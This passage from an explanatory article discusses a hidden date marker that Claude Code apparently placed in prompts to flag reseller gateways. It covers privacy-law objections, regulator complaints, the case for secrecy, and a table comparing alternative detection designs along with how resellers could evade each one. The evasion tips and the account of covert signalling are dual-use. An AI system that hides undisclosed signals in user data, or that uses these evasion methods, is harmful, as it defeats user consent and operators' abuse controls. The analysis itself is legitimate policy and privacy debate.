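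That gives Anthropic some basis for claiming that it had notified users. But a reader would probably not have guessed from this passage that Claude Code compared server names with a list of 147 domains and hid the result in a date. A general sentence in a privacy policy would not amount to consent under the ePrivacy Directive. Many company gateways came under Anthropic's separate terms for businesses, so the consumer policy may not have applied to them.

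Anthropic had a reason to close the accounts of customers who broke its terms, but breaking a contract does not cancel a person's rights under European privacy law. The code also checked the settings of many people who had not broken the terms.

数字生命卡兹克 wrote that Anthropic had breached the GDPR. The argument is plausible for users in Europe, but most of the people the marker was meant to detect were in China, where European law generally does not protect them. China has its own personal information law, which can apply to foreign companies that analyse the behaviour of people in the country. The vulnerability database's warning advised users but did not penalise Anthropic.

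### Complaints and decisions

Nobody appears to have filed a public lawsuit or regulatory complaint over the date marker itself, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on it. A complaint to a privacy regulator can stay confidential, so one may exist. The most formal public objection is an issue in Claude Code's GitHub repository. Agentpedia reports that the issue called the marker "unacceptable without explicit disclosure and user consent".

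Hanff's complaint about Claude's desktop app for Mac shows what might happen to a case about the marker. The app wrote a small file into the folders of seven web browsers so that a Claude browser extension could connect to the app, although he had not installed the extension. In an open letter to Anthropic, he argued that this was illegal without consent because it was not strictly necessary for the service he had requested. Galaxus, an online retailer that publishes its own technology news, reports that other data protection experts confirmed his findings but doubted that they amounted to a breach.

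Hanff complained to Malta's data protection commissioner on 27 April 2026. On 5 May, the commissioner transferred the complaint to Ireland, where the Anthropic company responsible for European users' data is based. The commissioner declined to investigate under the ePrivacy Directive, because Malta's version of the law covers only companies established in Malta, and told Hanff to take that part to the Irish regulator himself. Hanff expects the Irish regulator to refuse because he does not live in Ireland, as he says it did with an earlier complaint.

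A Maltese developer who complained about the date marker would probably run into the same problem. A developer living in Ireland would have a better chance. The GDPR also entitles European users to a copy of their personal data from Anthropic, which they could check for anything derived from the marker.

Anthropic's response has been limited. A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes noted that the company had not published a detailed account of what went wrong. Anthropic has since documented more of what Claude Code sends, but it does not appear to have promised never to hide a signal in a prompt again.

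### The case for secrecy

The best argument for keeping the marker secret is that a gateway's operator can delete any signal it knows about. Small resellers may not have the resources to search every new release for hidden ones.

Anthropic was also trying to solve a real problem. Resellers have used stolen cards, and a company spokesperson said that distillation attacks "pose a serious threat to national security", according to Belanger. One subscriber thought the marker served his interest, because stopping abuse might help keep cheap subscriptions available. The marker's three bits are a small intrusion on privacy compared with a passport check.

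Schmalbach accepts that Anthropic had good reasons to look for resellers, but he argues that the company could have disclosed the general practice without giving away the details, for instance by telling users that prompts may contain information about routing. Bank customers similarly know that the bank monitors payments for fraud, but they don't know which payments will trigger a check.

Even a vague notice might have made this particular marker useless. Someone who knew that prompts contained routing information could have run Claude Code with two different base URLs, compared the results, and found the changed apostrophe in an afternoon. Disclosure would therefore have required Anthropic to use a signal that still worked when people knew it existed.

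It is unclear how much Anthropic would have lost by disclosing the marker. By Shihipar's own account, the marker stayed in the program after Anthropic had stopped needing it, and Anthropic has not published any case that the marker helped it solve. The secrecy would be easier to defend if there were more evidence that it was brief and produced results.

### Open alternatives

Anthropic had several other ways to look for resale, some of which would have revealed more about its users than the marker did.

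| Design | What Anthropic learns | Who bears the burden | How a reseller can respond |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hidden marker | Type of server, whether the time zone is Chinese | Users with listed servers, without their knowledge | Change domains or, once aware of the marker, correct the date line |
| Documented telemetry field | The same | The same users, but they can see it and object | Delete the field or tell customers to turn telemetry off |
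| Refusal to run with listed servers | Nothing, if the check stays on the computer | Anyone whose server is wrongly on the list | Change domains |
| Identity checks | Name, identity document, face | Honest account holders | Pay someone to pass the check |
| Registered gateways | Which organisations run gateways, and where | Companies and hobbyists with their own gateways | Register through a shell company |
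| Server-side detection alone | No extra settings from the device, but more about prompts and accounts | Customers flagged by mistake | Vary the prompts and spread them over more accounts |

Thereallo suggests a documented telemetry field. A gateway could delete the field from a request, but not from the telemetry that Claude Code sends directly to Anthropic. That connection also gives Anthropic a network address, which can reveal more about a person than the marker did. Using a documented field would be more honest but not always more private. Anthropic would also miss any customer who followed a reseller's instructions to turn telemetry off.

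The most private option would be for the client to refuse to run with a listed server, because it could check the server against the list without telling Anthropic the result. Users would find out immediately and could ask for a correction. But the refusal would also block some innocent uses, such as running Claude Code with DeepSeek's own model. Resellers would learn at once that Anthropic had found them and could move to a new domain the same day. Schmalbach mentions blocking as one of the things Anthropic could have done openly.

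Identity checks collect the most personal information but identify only the person who opened the account. They require an honest programmer to submit a document and a selfie but miss a reseller's customers, who never go through the check. Because a large international market already exists for getting around identity checks, one developer thought the hidden marker would work better than they do until somebody discovered it.

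A company could register its gateway with Anthropic and receive a key to sign the requests that pass through it. Anthropic could then check that traffic less closely and the rest more closely. This would avoid many of the false matches that a list of domains produces, and a key is harder to fake than an apostrophe used as a marker. Registration would be a nuisance for someone running a small proxy on a laptop, so Anthropic would need an exception for local use, which resellers' customers might exploit.

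Server-side detection needs no hidden code on the user's computer, so it avoids the main objection to the marker. But the provider may use software to read prompts for signs of distillation, and prompts contain far more information than a time zone. Users also cannot inspect server-side detection. It works best with a clear notice, a limit on how long the provider keeps the results, and a person who can reverse a mistaken ban.

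For Claude Code, the most defensible approach would probably have been to combine server-side detection with a documented field, and to let companies register if they wanted fewer false alarms. Anthropic would have caught fewer careless resellers than it could with a secret signal, but it would not have given security teams a reason to search the next release for more hidden signals.

Anthropic has since shown with its output watermark that a company can disclose a mark and still keep the important part, the key, secret. It disclosed the watermark under an EU code of practice, but no comparable code covers marks that a client puts into its users' prompts.
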